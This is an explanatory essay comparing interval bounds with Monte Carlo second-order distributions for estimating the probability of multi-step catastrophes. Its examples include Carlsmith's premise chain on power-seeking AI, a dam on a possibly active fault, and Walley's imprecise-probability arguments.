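# Intervals versus Probability Distributions for Chains of Uncertain Catastrophe Steps

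## Two ways to carry uncertainty through a chain of steps

Risk analysts often estimate the probability of a catastrophe by splitting it into a chain of steps, all of which must happen, and multiplying the probabilities of the steps. For catastrophes that have never happened, those probabilities are usually rough guesses, and the final estimate should reflect that uncertainty. Suppose a catastrophe needs six steps, and the analyst knows only that each has a probability between 0.1 and 1. One common method multiplies the six lowest values together and the six highest values together, giving a range from one in a million to 1. Another assigns a probability distribution to each range, then repeatedly draws a value for each step and multiplies the six values. With one popular choice of distribution, only about 1 in 720 of these products is above 10%. The two methods start from the same six ranges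 but would give readers very different ideas of the danger.

### The chain rule

Both methods multiply, and the chain rule of probability is what makes this legitimate. For two events A and B, the conditional probability of B given A, or P(B | A), is P(A and B) divided by P(A). Rearranging gives P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A). Repeating the move for each further event gives, for six steps:

P(all six) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × … × P(6 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5)

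Each factor on the right is a *step probability*, the probability that one step happens given that all earlier steps have happened. The product is the *chain probability*, the probability that every step happens.

Multiplying conditional probabilities works even when the events are not independent, meaning that one event changes the probability of another. Suppose a plant has a main pump and a backup pump, and each fails in 1 storm out of 100. The same flooding tends to reach both, so the backup fails in half of the storms that knock out the main pump. The probability of losing both in a storm is 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.5%. The conditional probability of 0.5 fully accounts for the link between the pumps. Multiplying the two overall failure rates would ignore that link and give 0.01%, which is fifty times too low.

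The analyst has to judge each later step as if the earlier ones had already happened, which is hard. Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) uses a chain of six premises to estimate the risk that AI systems that seek power against human wishes will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith gives 65% to the first premise, that it will become possible and affordable to build the relevant kind of AI system. The second premise, that there will be strong incentives to build such systems, gets 80% given the first, and the third gets 40% given the first two. Carlsmith warns that people may fail to imagine what they would believe if the earlier premises turned out true, and may therefore treat the premises as less correlated than they are. If the premises support one another, this mistake makes the probabilities for later steps too low, although multiplying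 them is still a valid method. Carlsmith also notes that a chain gives a lower bound on the total risk, since a catastrophe can happen by a route that skips one of the premises.

### Multiplying the ends

An *interval* gives the lowest and highest possible values of a quantity without specifying which values in between are more likely. *A Holistic Approach to Uncertainty Quantification with Application to Supersonic Nozzle Thrust* (Roy and Balch, 2012) calls it "the weakest statement of knowledge" an analyst can make about a quantity. *Interval propagation* calculates the range of a result from the intervals of its inputs. When the chain probability is a product of six positive step probabilities, raising any of them raises the product, so the lowest chain probability comes from multiplying the six lowest values and the highest from multiplying the six highest.

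Lowest: 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000001, or one in a million

Highest: 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1

In more complicated formulas, careless interval arithmetic can produce bounds wider than the inputs justify. According to Ferson, Ginzburg and Akçakaya's *Whereof one cannot speak*, interval bounds are the best possible if each uncertain quantity appears only once in the formula. A chain of six separate steps meets this condition. Both ends of the interval are also reachable, because six steps at 0.1 and six steps at 1 are both consistent with what the analyst said. The bounds hold however the six unknown values are related to one another.

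The result is correct and extremely wide. It covers six powers of ten, and it includes certainty that the catastrophe will happen.

### Sampling from distributions

The other method requires more detail about each step. The analyst gives each step a *second-order distribution*, which is a probability distribution over the value of a probability. For example, the analyst can specify an even chance that the probability of step three is below 0.3, whereas an interval would give only the lower and upper bounds.

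People often use the *log-uniform distribution* when they are unsure of even the rough size of a number. It makes the logarithm of the number equally likely to fall anywhere in its range. On a range from 0.1 to 1, the stretch from 0.1 to 0.2 therefore gets the same probability as the stretch from 0.4 to 0.8, since both are doublings. Half of the probability lies below about 0.32, although the ordinary midpoint of the range is 0.55. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018), a paper on whether other civilisations exist, uses this distribution, from 0.1 to 1, for two of its factors: the fraction of stars that have planets, and the number of habitable planets in each system that has planets.

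*Monte Carlo sampling* then combines the six distributions by repetition. In a single draw, the computer picks a random number u, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and takes 10 to the power −u as the value of the first step probability. That makes the value log-uniform between 0.1 and 1. The computer does the same for the other five steps with a fresh random number each time, multiplies the six values and records the product. Then it starts again. Three draws might look like this:

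| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 | Chain probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draw | 0.631 | 0.195 | 0.331 | 0.117 | 0.891 | 0.437 | 0.19% |
| Second draw | 0.759 | 0.468 | 0.832 | 0.389 | 0.229 | 0.537 | 1.4% |
| Third draw | 0.132 | 0.302 | 0.107 | 0.501 | 0.174 | 0.245 | 0.009% |

After many thousands of draws, the recorded products form a distribution for the chain probability. The six-step example is simple enough to solve exactly, so the figures below are the values that a long run of draws would approach.

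The *median*, the value with half of the draws below it and half above, is 0.1%. The *mean*, the average of all the draws, is 0.36%. It is higher than the median because a small number of large products raise the mean but barely change the median. When the draws for different steps are independent, the mean of the product equals the product of the means. A single log-uniform step has a mean of 0.9/ln 10, or about 0.39, so the mean for the six-step chain is (0.9/ln 10)⁶.

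A *percentile* is the value below which a given percentage of the draws fall. The central 90% of draws lie between the 5th percentile of the chain probability, about 0.007%, and the 95th, about 1.5%. That range spans a little over two powers of ten, while the interval spans six. About 8% of draws exceed 1%. The chance of the chain probability exceeding 10% is 1/720, or 0.14%, and the chance of it exceeding 50% is roughly one in a million. Nearly all the draws land well inside the interval bounds because a high value on one step is usually combined with low values on others.

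By drawing a fresh random number for each step, the sampling procedure assumes that learning the true probability of step one would give the analyst no information about the true probability of step two. This assumption of independence concerns the analyst's uncertainty. It is easy to confuse with the assumption that the events themselves are independent, which the chain rule does not require.

More computing reduces only the sampling noise. In a run of 10,000 draws, only about 14 would be above 10%, so the estimate of 1/720 would be somewhat noisy. Roy and Balch point out that the error in a sampled mean shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, and that estimates for rare events converge more slowly still. Ten million draws would make the noise negligible but add no evidence about any of the six steps. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) lists "garbage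 in, garbage out" among the drawbacks of Monte Carlo simulation when the input distributions are poor.

Working risk models use the same procedure with more detailed inputs. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) estimates the damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks. Each step's probability is conditional on the success of the earlier steps. For each probability, experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values. The method fits a distribution to their answers, draws one value for every step, and multiplies the values along the attack path. Unlike in the six-step example, the experts supply a best guess and a confidence level, so the shape of the distribution reflects at least some judgement. The method also differs by taking all the values in each draw from a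 single expert, so one expert's general pessimism can affect a whole chain. Fully independent sampling would dilute that effect by combining values from different experts.

### Chance and ignorance

The randomness in these draws represents ignorance rather than chance in the world. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these two kinds of uncertainty, which engineers often mix up. Aleatory uncertainty, or variability, is chance variation in the thing under study, such as the wind load on a building, and no amount of data removes it. Epistemic uncertainty, or ignorance, is the observer's lack of knowledge, and it shrinks as the observer learns more. In the paper's simplest example, an engineer who knows exactly how a structure's strength and load vary can calculate a single failure probability of 0.27%. If the engineer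 is unsure of the averages and spreads used in the calculation, the failure probability becomes uncertain too.

The six-step chain has the same two layers. Each step has a probability, and the range from 0.1 to 1 describes the analyst's ignorance of that probability. A draw of 0.19% is therefore one candidate for the size of the risk, not a simulated history in which the catastrophe either happened or did not. Murray and colleagues state explicitly that all the randomness in their draws represents the analyst's ignorance.

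Monte Carlo sampling best suits variability, where an analyst can often check a distribution against data. *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (Kutej and Rass, 2026), a review that draws on about 370 publications, lists Monte Carlo sampling among the typical tools for variability, and interval analysis and expert elicitation among the typical tools for ignorance. *Different methods are needed to propagate ignorance and variability* (Ferson and Ginzburg, 1996) argues that analysts should treat the two separately, and that the usual way of doing so, second-order Monte Carlo simulation, often requires unjustified assumptions.

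### The same ranges, two answers

Practitioners disagree about this even in very small cases. In *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do*, Ferson (1996) describes asking an email list of risk analysts what can be said about the product of two numbers, knowing only that one lies between 0.2 and 0.4 and the other between 0.3 and 0.5. About two-thirds of the 55 respondents gave the interval from 0.06 to 0.2. Almost a third wanted a probabilistic treatment, and most of those described Monte Carlo sampling with every value in each number's range equally likely. Two respondents proposed treating every value of the product between 0.06 and 0.2 as equally likely.

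The interval and the Monte Carlo distribution have the same outer limits, but the distribution makes products near either limit much less probable than products in the middle. Ferson argues that nothing in the statement of the problem justifies this, since it allows the product to be exactly 0.06 or exactly 0.2. Ferson assumes that probabilities in risk analysis should represent frequencies, but concedes that most theorists take them to measure a person's degree of belief. On the degree-of-belief view, an analyst may put a distribution on anything but must still justify choosing that particular distribution.

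The choice between an interval and a probability distribution can matter in practice. Roy and Balch work through a rocket-type nozzle that must deliver a thrust of at least 2,600 newtons with 95% confidence. The effective radius of its exit lies between 0.016 and 0.02 metres, but the engineers don't know where in that range. If they keep the radius as an interval, they can rely on 2,647.6 newtons at that confidence level. Treating every radius in the range as equally likely raises the figure to 2,688.8 newtons, though no measurement of the nozzle supports the extra 41.

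In that case the requirement is met either way. With six steps instead of one uncertain radius, the gap is far larger. If every step probability were 0.9, which the six ranges permit, the chain probability would be 53%, but under the sampling a figure that high has a probability of roughly one in a million. The analyst supplied only the six ranges, so what justifies the high confidence in the second answer that the risk is not above 10%?

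## What an interval claims

An interval gives only the lower and upper limits of a step's probability. An analyst who gives the range from 0.1 to 1, usually written [0.1, 1], is not offering the midpoint, 0.55, as a best guess, or saying that values near the ends are unlikely or as likely as the rest.

### Ranges with other meanings

Other kinds of range are written the same way but do not set limits on what is possible. A 95% *confidence interval* comes from applying a procedure to data. Over repeated samples, 95% of the intervals it produces contain the true value, so the true value may lie outside any one of them. An expert's 90% range is a judgement that the true value has a 90% chance of lying inside it and a 10% chance of lying outside.

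Multiplying the ends of ranges like these does not give true bounds on the chain probability. Suppose an expert gives 90% ranges for six steps and is perfectly calibrated, so that nine in ten such ranges contain the true value. If the misses are independent, the chance that all six ranges contain the true value is 0.9⁶, or 53%. That chance could be as low as 40% if the expert never misses on two steps at once, or as high as 90% if the misses always occur together.

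A *uniform distribution*, which makes every value in a range equally likely, is the most common stand-in for an interval. Guidelines from NIST, the US agency for measurement standards, recommend it when a laboratory is practically certain that a quantity lies between two limits and has no contradictory information. But the substitution adds information. A uniform distribution on [0.2, 0.4] implies an even chance that the value is above 0.3, while the interval alone doesn't specify that chance.

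The information that a uniform distribution adds to an interval also depends on how the analyst expresses the quantity. Suppose a flood has an annual probability between 1% and 10%, or an average waiting time between 10 and 100 years. Treating every annual probability in the range as equally likely gives an even chance that it is above 5.5%. Treating every average waiting time as equally likely gives an even chance that the annual probability is above 1.8%, which corresponds to a wait of 55 years. The interval is the same either way. Bradley (2019), in *Imprecise Probabilities*, gives a similar case from climate modelling. The speed at which ice falls in clouds and the time it stays there are inversely related, so they cannot both have uniform distributions.

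### Ferson's argument

Ferson asked risk analysts about the product of a number A in [0.2, 0.4] and a number B in [0.3, 0.5]. The complaint in his question was that the limits alone cannot justify a distribution for AB with a peak in the middle. It rests on the view that a risk analysis should report how often harmful values occur, and that an analyst's beliefs are no substitute for evidence about that. If only the limits are known, AB could be 0.2 every time, so a method that treats values near 0.2 as rare may understate how often harm occurs.

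The peak is sizable even with only two factors. If A and B are uniform and independent, AB has about a 15% chance of falling in the middle tenth of its range and about a 1.3% chance of falling in the top tenth, from 0.186 to 0.2.

Another of Ferson's problems shows the harm this can do when the quantities vary from case to case. A lies somewhere in [0.2, 0.3], and B varies in a known way, with a median of 5. An analyst who puts a uniform distribution on A and runs a Monte Carlo simulation finds that AB is below 1 about 15% of the time. But if A is 0.2 in every case, AB is below 1 whenever B is below 5, which is half the time. Ferson and Ginzburg's general rule is to use interval analysis for ignorance and probability theory for variability. Bradley quotes the engineers Oberkampf and Helton, who call it "grossly inappropriate" to conclude that extreme outcomes are improbable when the analyst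 knows only intervals for the inputs.

The argument depends largely on the premise about frequencies, and Ferson concedes that a uniform distribution may be reasonable when the aim is to represent a single underlying number. In a catastrophe chain that can happen only once, each step probability is a single unknown number. There is no frequency with which it takes high values, so Ferson's complaint about misstated frequencies does not directly apply.

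The uniform distribution also has a problem that does not depend on frequencies, which is that its usual justification gives different answers when applied to different quantities. That justification is the *principle of insufficient reason*, which Ferson traces to Laplace and which says to treat all values as equally likely when there is no reason to favour one over another. Most of the respondents who wanted a probabilistic answer applied the principle to A and B and then multiplied. Two respondents applied it to AB itself, which gives the top tenth of the range 10% of the probability instead of 1.3%. Ferson thinks the second answer is a little more reasonable, but still unjustified.

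The six-step chain has the same problem on a larger scale. A log-uniform distribution on each step gives a 1 in 720 chance that the chain probability exceeds 10%. A log-uniform distribution on the chain probability itself, from one in a million to 1, gives a 1 in 6 chance. More combinations of step values produce middling products than extreme ones, but this supports the 1 in 720 figure only if the analyst already has grounds for weighting those combinations equally.

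### Buying and selling prices

The statistician Peter Walley defends ranges on different grounds, which apply even if probabilities are degrees of belief. On the standard Bayesian view, a person's probability for an event is their fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. They should be willing to buy the ticket for slightly less than that price and sell it for slightly more. In *Measures of uncertainty in expert systems* (1996), Walley calls the assumption that such a price always exists the "dogma of precision". In his counterexample, someone who knows only that an urn contains coloured balls has no good basis for choosing one exact price for a bet that the first ball drawn will be red.

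Walley therefore uses two prices. The *lower probability* of an event is the most a person would pay for the $1 ticket, and the *upper probability* is the least the person would accept for it. Between those prices, the person is not committed to buying or selling.

These prices multiply along a chain as the ends of intervals do. Suppose an analyst would pay 10 cents for a $1 ticket on step one and, if step one happens, 10 cents for a $1 ticket on step two. The analyst can spend 1 cent on a tenth of a step-one ticket. If step one happens, the tenth pays 10 cents, which buys the step-two ticket. So 1 cent buys a $1 payout if both steps happen, and the lower probability of the pair is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. With six steps, each with a probability in [0.1, 1], the analyst would pay at most a ten-thousandth of a cent for a $1 ticket on the whole catastrophe and would not sell one for less than $1.

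Walley rejects the common interpretation of an interval's ends as bounds on a correct but unknown probability, except in special cases, because he thinks that probability has no useful meaning in most problems. Analysts who estimate catastrophe chains usually assume that each step has a probability they are unsure of. Multiplying the ends across steps gives the same result under both interpretations.

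Walley also objects to using a formula to pick one distribution when a person's judgements allow many. For example, a person might judge that a football team is no more likely to win than not to win, at least as likely to win as to draw, and at least as likely to draw as to lose. *Maximum entropy*, a method that picks the most spread-out distribution consistent with the stated information, gives each result a probability of one third. It would give the same probabilities for someone who knew nothing about the match, so the three judgements have no effect on the answer.

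### Bounds too wide to use

A critic can accept all this and still object that a range from one in a million to 1 is too wide to be useful. Each extra step with a probability in [0.1, 1] widens the range further, because it divides the lower bound by ten and leaves the upper bound at 1.

Ferson (2014), in *Uncertainty*, a talk to a US advisory board on biosecurity, replies that bounds should be wide when the uncertainty is huge. He says anyone who finds them too wide should add the missing information, and that if no more is available, a narrower answer would mislead people. Wide bounds can also help analysts identify which inputs to study further.

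The range for the six-step chain is extremely wide mostly because the inputs are very loose. Its top is 1 only because the analyst allowed every step to be certain. Evidence that capped a single step at 0.1 would cap the whole chain at 10%, whatever the other five steps were. If all six ranges were [0.3, 0.7], the chain probability would lie between 0.07% and 12%. The upper end would still be about 160 times the lower, but the range would rule out a probable catastrophe without any assumption about how the six values are distributed or related.

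Bradley argues that a wide range can improve a decision even though it makes the decision harder. A planner who hears that climate models predict a moderate average rise in sea level may build flood defences that cannot cope with a large one. Seeing the full range would discourage that mistake. Bradley admits that a range can be too wide. The scenarios consistent with climate models run from an ice age to lethal heat, and no plan does well in all of them.

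An interval that represents complete ignorance can also fail to narrow when evidence arrives. Suppose a coin's chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, and the analyst considers every possible starting distribution over that chance. The coin then lands heads in eight of ten tosses. Some starting distributions put so much weight on very low or very high chances that the tosses barely change them, so the range for the probability of heads on the next toss still runs from 0 to 1. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), this did not trouble Walley, who regarded total ignorance as a trivial state from which nobody should expect useful conclusions and thought that only slightly more informative starting points could lead to reasonable ones.

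One solution is to limit how much evidence it can take to shift the starting distributions. Teaching slides from SIPTA (2006), a society for research on imprecise probabilities, use Walley's example of drawing marbles from a bag, in which the draws are blue, green, blue, blue, green and red. Under one such limit, the probability that the next marble is red ranges from r/(n + s) to (r + s)/(n + s), where r is the number of reds so far, n is the number of draws and s is a constant that sets how slowly the range narrows. Before any draws, the range is 0 to 1. After these six draws, with s set to 1, it is 1/7 to 2/7. Intervals can therefore narrow with evidence, but this method needs repeated draws, which an unprecedented catastrophe does not provide.

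### Sharp ends on vague judgements

The ends of an interval are judgements too. An analyst who cannot defend 0.3 as the exact probability of a step may find it just as hard to defend 0.1 rather than 0.08 as the exact lower limit. Putting a range around each end only repeats the problem. The philosopher Jon Williamson, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, concludes that people should use a single precise probability instead of a range.

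Walley denies that stating an interval requires twice as much precision as stating a single number. Someone can say that Aristotle lived between 400 and 300 BC without claiming that either date is exact. An analyst can likewise set a lower limit well below the lowest value they take seriously. If they hesitate between 0.08 and 0.1, they can write 0.08, or 0.05 to be safe.

This reply works as long as the analyst errs towards wider ranges, and a chain compounds any failure to do so. Six steps capped at 0.7 give a maximum of 12%. If the caps should have been 0.8, the true maximum is 26%. An analyst who wants a useful answer has a motive to trim the ranges, and the resulting bounds would still look like guarantees.

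The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a practical answer to the worry about endless ranges, which is that a model of uncertainty should be only as complicated as its purpose requires. A model of the tides has to include the moon, but a calculation of a cannonball's path can ignore it, and neither needs to include Venus. Others have tried to make the endpoints themselves less sharp. *The generalized maximum entropy trapezoidal probability density function* (2008) derives a distribution for quantities whose limits are inexact, though this again assigns probabilities to the values within those limits. Lyon (2015), in *Vague Credence*, combines precise and imprecise probabilities in a single model, on the view that they represent different aspects of a vague belief.

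### What people know about the inside

An analyst who gives an interval is undecided about the values inside it. The philosopher Mark Kaplan, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, distinguishes this from being indifferent, which means having judged the options equal. An undecided person has made no such judgement. The interval therefore doesn't imply that six steps all at their highest values are as credible a combination as any other, though many people would object to it on that ground. Their feeling that six high values would be a coincidence also relies on the six being unrelated, which is a further belief about the steps.

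The objection is right about analysts who know more than the limits. Ferson concedes this in his talk, where he describes interval analysis as "saying less than you know" and probability theory as saying more. Walley's football match shows how bounds can lose information. The three judgements imply that the probability of a win is between 1/3 and 1/2, of a draw between 1/4 and 1/2, and of a loss between 0 and 1/3. But Walley (1999) points out in *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability* that those bounds also permit probabilities of 1/3 for a win, 1/2 for a draw and 1/6 for a loss. This would make a draw more likely than a win, which the person explicitly ruled out. Walley's remedy is to keep the whole set of distributions that fit the judgements, of which the bounds are only a summary.

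Using only bounds can discard information about independence in the same way. *Independence with Lower and Upper Probabilities* (Chrisman, 2013) considers two unconnected coins, each with a chance of heads between 1/4 and 3/4. The chance of two heads is between 1/16 and 9/16. If the analyst keeps only the bounds on each set of joint outcomes, seeing the first coin land heads widens the range for the second coin's chance of heads to between 1/8 and 7/8, even though the first coin does not affect the second.

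An analyst can use some of this extra knowledge in a chain without a distribution. Suppose the analyst believes that whatever would make step two likely would make step three unlikely, so that their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. Their product is then at most 0.25, which lowers the top of the six-step range from 100% to 25%. A vaguer belief, such as that a value near 1 would be surprising, does not change either end of the range. To use that belief, the analyst has to say how surprising the value would be by assigning probabilities to the values inside the range.

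## What a probability distribution over a probability means

An analyst who assigns probabilities to the values inside a range can say, for example, "there is a 30% chance that the risk is below 1%". The risk is already a probability, so the 30% needs an interpretation. It could express uncertainty about an objective chance, about which expert is right, about which model of the world holds, or about what the analyst would believe after more thought. Some of these interpretations make much more sense than others when the catastrophe can happen only once.

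### An unknown chance

The most natural reading is that the catastrophe has an objective chance that the analyst doesn't know. This reading fits dice well. In *Higher Order Probabilities*, first presented in 1987, Kyburg (2013) considers the tenth toss of a die that may be loaded. Each possible loading gives the six faces certain long-run frequencies, and the analyst has a degree of belief in each loading. Enough tosses would show which loading the die has.

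A large population can play the same role as a long series of tosses. In *Elicitation of Probabilities for Belief Networks*, Druzdzel and van der Gaag (2013) treat whatever an expert can say as constraints on a "true, yet unknown" distribution. They assume that all distributions satisfying the constraints are equally likely, which gives a second-order distribution for each probability they need. Their example is HIV infection, where morbidity tables give a prevalence of 0.5% and further studies could determine many of the other numbers. The assumption of equal likelihood is the principle of insufficient reason again, but the distribution concerns something researchers can measure.

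A one-off catastrophe has no population and no series of tosses. Pearl (2013), in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, points out that once an event has happened or failed to happen, its probability is one or zero, so no observation can show that the earlier probability was 1% and not 5%. Some philosophers think that single events still have objective chances. But if the present state of the world already determines whether the catastrophe will happen, its chance is now either zero or one. "There is a 30% chance that the risk is below 1%" would then mean that there is a 30% chance that the risk is zero and a 70% chance that the catastrophe is certain. Hardly anyone who says it means that.

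### Which expert is right

Analysts often get their numbers from experts, so the 30% might describe doubt about whom to believe. If three out of ten experts put the risk below 1%, it does not follow that those three have a 30% chance of being right. *Second Order Probabilities for Uncertain and Conflicting Evidence* (Paaß, 2013) gives a way to turn expert opinions into a distribution by treating each expert's answer as a measurement with random error. An investigator starts with a distribution over the true probability, judges how likely the expert would be to give each answer for each possible true value, and applies Bayes' theorem.

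Suppose the investigator begins with an even chance that the risk is below 1%. An expert would say "below 1%" in 80% of cases where that is true and in 30% of cases where it is false. If the expert says it, the investigator's probability rises to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.3), or 73%. If a second expert with the same error rates and independent errors also says "below 1%", the probability rises to 88%. If the second expert only repeats the first, the probability stays at 73%. Paaß notes that measurements may be correlated when they draw on common information, though the formula is much simpler if they are not.

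This method usually gives a tighter answer than intervals, because intervals always allow for the worst errors. The extra precision comes from the investigator's judgement of how experts err. For weather forecasts, the investigator could check that judgement against a long record. No such record exists for unprecedented catastrophes, and it's unclear what the experts would be measuring if the catastrophe has no objective chance. An expert could still be "right" by having the best model of the world, or by holding the view the investigator would reach after hearing all the arguments. In either case, the meaning of the 30% depends on one of the two remaining readings.

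### Which model of the world holds

Pearl develops an idea of the statistician Bruno de Finetti, who held that a probability is uncertain when it depends on other uncertain facts, which Pearl calls contingencies. In his example, a football team's chance of winning depends on whether the league suspends its star player, whether the field is dry, and whether the players will get a bonus. The team has a 70% chance of winning if all three are favourable and a 40% chance if all three are unfavourable. Weighting the chances for all eight combinations by the combinations' probabilities gives an overall chance of 53%, with a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points.

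In this example, "there is a 14% chance that the probability of a win is below 50%" means there is a 14% chance that the star is suspended, the field is wet and there is no bonus. The statement has this meaning even though the match is a one-off event, and even if there is no objective chance of winning.

We can describe the risk of a catastrophe in the same way. Suppose geologists think there is a 30% chance that the fault under a dam is inactive and a 70% chance that it is active. The dam has a 0.5% chance of failing this century if the fault is inactive and a 6% chance if it is active. Saying there is a 30% chance that the risk is below 1% then means there is a 30% chance that the fault is inactive, which the geologists could check by digging a trench.

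The weakness of this reading is that the spread depends on which contingencies the analyst chooses to list. A second team might agree with the geologists about everything but also list whether a large earthquake will strike this century. If the fault is active, the chance of such an earthquake is 10%. The dam then has a 55% chance of failing if the earthquake strikes and a 0.56% chance if it doesn't, which averages to the same 6% for an active fault. But the risk is now below 1% unless the fault is active and the earthquake strikes, so this team reports a 93% chance that the risk is below 1%. Both teams still put the overall probability of failure at 4.35%.

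According to Pearl, de Finetti warned that a clever choice of contingencies can produce any spread while leaving the probability unchanged. Pearl's illustration is a hidden bell that rings only if a coin lands heads. If the bell counts as a contingency, the probability of heads given whether it rings is always 0 or 1. Yet learning that the bell exists makes nobody less confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. Pearl therefore excludes consequences of the event and keeps its direct causes, described at the level of detail that people ordinarily use. This rule excludes the bell, but it does not settle whether to list the earthquake. Pearl concedes that people's sense of confidence often varies with the assumptions they happen to spell out.

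### What more thought would show

The 30% can also describe the analyst's own future opinion. Skyrms (2006), in *Diachronic Coherence and Radical Probabilism*, defends probabilities of probabilities on this basis. In a market for tickets that pay $1 if an event happens, tomorrow's price for a ticket will be a fact, so people can bet on it today. Skyrms argues that these bets may be less problematic than ordinary ones, because tomorrow's price will be known tomorrow, while we may never learn whether some propositions are true.

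This reading works for one-off catastrophes and needs neither an objective chance nor a list of causes, but the analyst has to say how much more thought or evidence they have in mind. After another afternoon of reading, their estimate would probably be close to their current one. If they waited until the catastrophe had happened or become impossible, their probability would be 1 or 0. An analyst who now puts the risk at 4% should therefore give a 96% chance that their final probability will be 0.

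On this reading, spread measures how much the analyst expects to learn, which can differ from how ignorant they are. Pearl gives the example of a patient at a specialist clinic whose chance of gastric cancer is 10%, based only on the clinic's general figures. The doctor feels unsure of the 10% because the patient's answers to questions might change it a great deal. If the patient refuses to answer any questions, the doctor no longer expects the figure to change, but has no more reason to trust it. An unprecedented catastrophe may be a similar case. On this reading, an analyst who expects no useful evidence about it would have no spread, despite knowing very little.

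### Collapse to the mean

*Uncertainty about Probability* (Howard, 1988), a paper on nuclear power plants, gives a definition that covers most of these cases. The uncertain quantity is a "definitive" number, one the analyst would adopt as their probability if they knew it. For example, an analyst who learned that the fault was active would adopt 6% as the dam's risk.

That definition is enough to show that, for a single event, a second-order distribution collapses to its mean. Let C be the catastrophe, and let p₁, p₂ and so on be the possible values of the definitive number p. The analyst gives these values the probabilities w₁, w₂ and so on. By definition, P(C | p = p₁) = p₁, and likewise for the other values. The ordinary rule for combining cases then gives:

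P(C) = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

The right-hand side is the mean of the second-order distribution. For the dam, it is 0.3 × 0.5% + 0.7 × 6% = 4.35%.

An analyst who kept the same second-order distribution but used another number for C could accept bets that together guarantee a loss. Suppose the dam's analyst would sell a $1 ticket on failure for 3 cents. By the analyst's own figures, a $1 ticket on "the fault is inactive and the dam fails" is worth 0.15 cents, and one on "the fault is active and the dam fails" is worth 4.2 cents. A trader could sell the analyst both of these for 4.35 cents and buy the ticket on failure for 3 cents. If the dam fails, the trader owes the analyst $1 on one ticket and collects $1 on another. If it doesn't fail, no ticket pays. The analyst loses 1.35 cents in both cases.

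Skyrms proves the same result for future opinions. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if tomorrow's probability of catastrophe is 6%, and a second pays $1 if tomorrow's probability is 6% and the catastrophe also happens. If tomorrow's probability is 6%, the first ticket will then be worth $1 and the second 6 cents. Otherwise, both will be worthless. Either way, the second ticket will be worth 6% of the first tomorrow, so unless it also costs 6% as much today, a trader can profit without risk. Today's probability of catastrophe, given that tomorrow's probability will be 6%, must therefore be 6%. Repeating the argument for every possible value shows that today's probability must equal the mean of tomorrow's, so an analyst who expects to lower their estimate after more thought should lower it now.

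Kyburg extends the argument from bets to decisions in general. Suppose an action has value L if the catastrophe happens and M if it doesn't. For a known risk p, its expected value is pL + (1 − p)M. Averaging this over the possible values of p simply replaces p with its mean. Two second-order distributions with the same mean therefore lead to the same choice of action, however different their spreads. Kyburg argues that this holds even when the inner probabilities are frequencies and the outer ones are degrees of belief. A bet on the tenth toss pays according to the result of that toss, so the die's long-run frequencies matter only as a guide to what to believe about that result.

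The mean can differ greatly from the median. Howard shows that consistency requires using the mean as the probability of a single event, and notes that people sometimes suggest the median instead. In the log-uniform six-step chain, an analyst who gives the median, 0.1%, as the probability of the catastrophe understates it by a factor of more than three on their own assumptions.

### Multiplying uncertain steps

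For a chain, the number that matters is the mean of a product. Take two steps with uncertain probabilities X and Y. The mean of XY is the sum, over every pair of possible values x and y, of

x × y × P(X = x and Y = y)

If the analyst's uncertainties about the steps are independent, P(X = x and Y = y) equals P(X = x) × P(Y = y). The sum then splits into two separate sums, one over x and one over y, which are the means of X and Y:

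mean(XY) = mean(X) × mean(Y)

The same argument works for any number of independent steps. For a one-off catastrophe, the analyst could therefore replace each distribution with its mean before multiplying and get the same probability. Here are three very different sets of beliefs about the six steps, all with the same mean for each step:

| Belief about each step probability | Median chain probability | Chance that the chain probability is above 10% | Probability of the catastrophe |
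|---|---|---|---|
| It is exactly 0.391 | 0.36% | 0% | 0.36% |
| It is log-uniform between 0.1 and 1 | 0.1% | 0.14% | 0.36% |
| It is 1 with probability 0.391, and otherwise 0 | 0% | 0.36% | 0.36% |

If the uncertainties about the steps are independent, the probability of a one-off catastrophe depends only on the mean of each step's distribution, not on its spread.

If the uncertainties are not independent, a further term appears. The *covariance* of X and Y is the mean of (X − mean(X)) × (Y − mean(Y)). It is positive when the two tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. Multiplying out the brackets and averaging gives mean(XY) − mean(X) × mean(Y), so

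mean(XY) = mean(X) × mean(Y) + covariance(X, Y)

Suppose a chain has two steps, and each step's probability is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. If the two probabilities are independent, the probability that both steps happen is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. If they are always equal, it is the average of 0.01 and 0.81, or 41%. If one is always 0.9 when the other is 0.1, it is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%. The covariances between the two probabilities in these cases are 0, 0.16 and −0.16.

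The chain rule still holds in all three cases, but the probability of step two given step one is 50% only in the first. When the two step probabilities are always equal, step one happening is evidence that both are 0.9. The analyst's probability for step two should then rise from 50% to 0.41/0.5, or 82%, and 0.5 × 0.82 is 41% again. An analyst who fully imagines step one having happened before judging step two has already included the covariance, but judging the steps separately and multiplying the means leaves it out. Carlsmith's worry that people fail to imagine the earlier premises being true is partly about this mistake.

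### Learning from events

The collapse to the mean applies to a single event with no further information. Pearl describes a defective machine that makes double-headed coins 49% of the time, double-tailed coins 49% of the time and fair coins 2% of the time. The first toss of one of its coins has a 50% chance of heads, the same as an ordinary coin. After one head, an ordinary coin still has a 50% chance of heads on the next toss, but the machine's coin has a 99% chance. After a head and a tail, the machine's coin must be fair.

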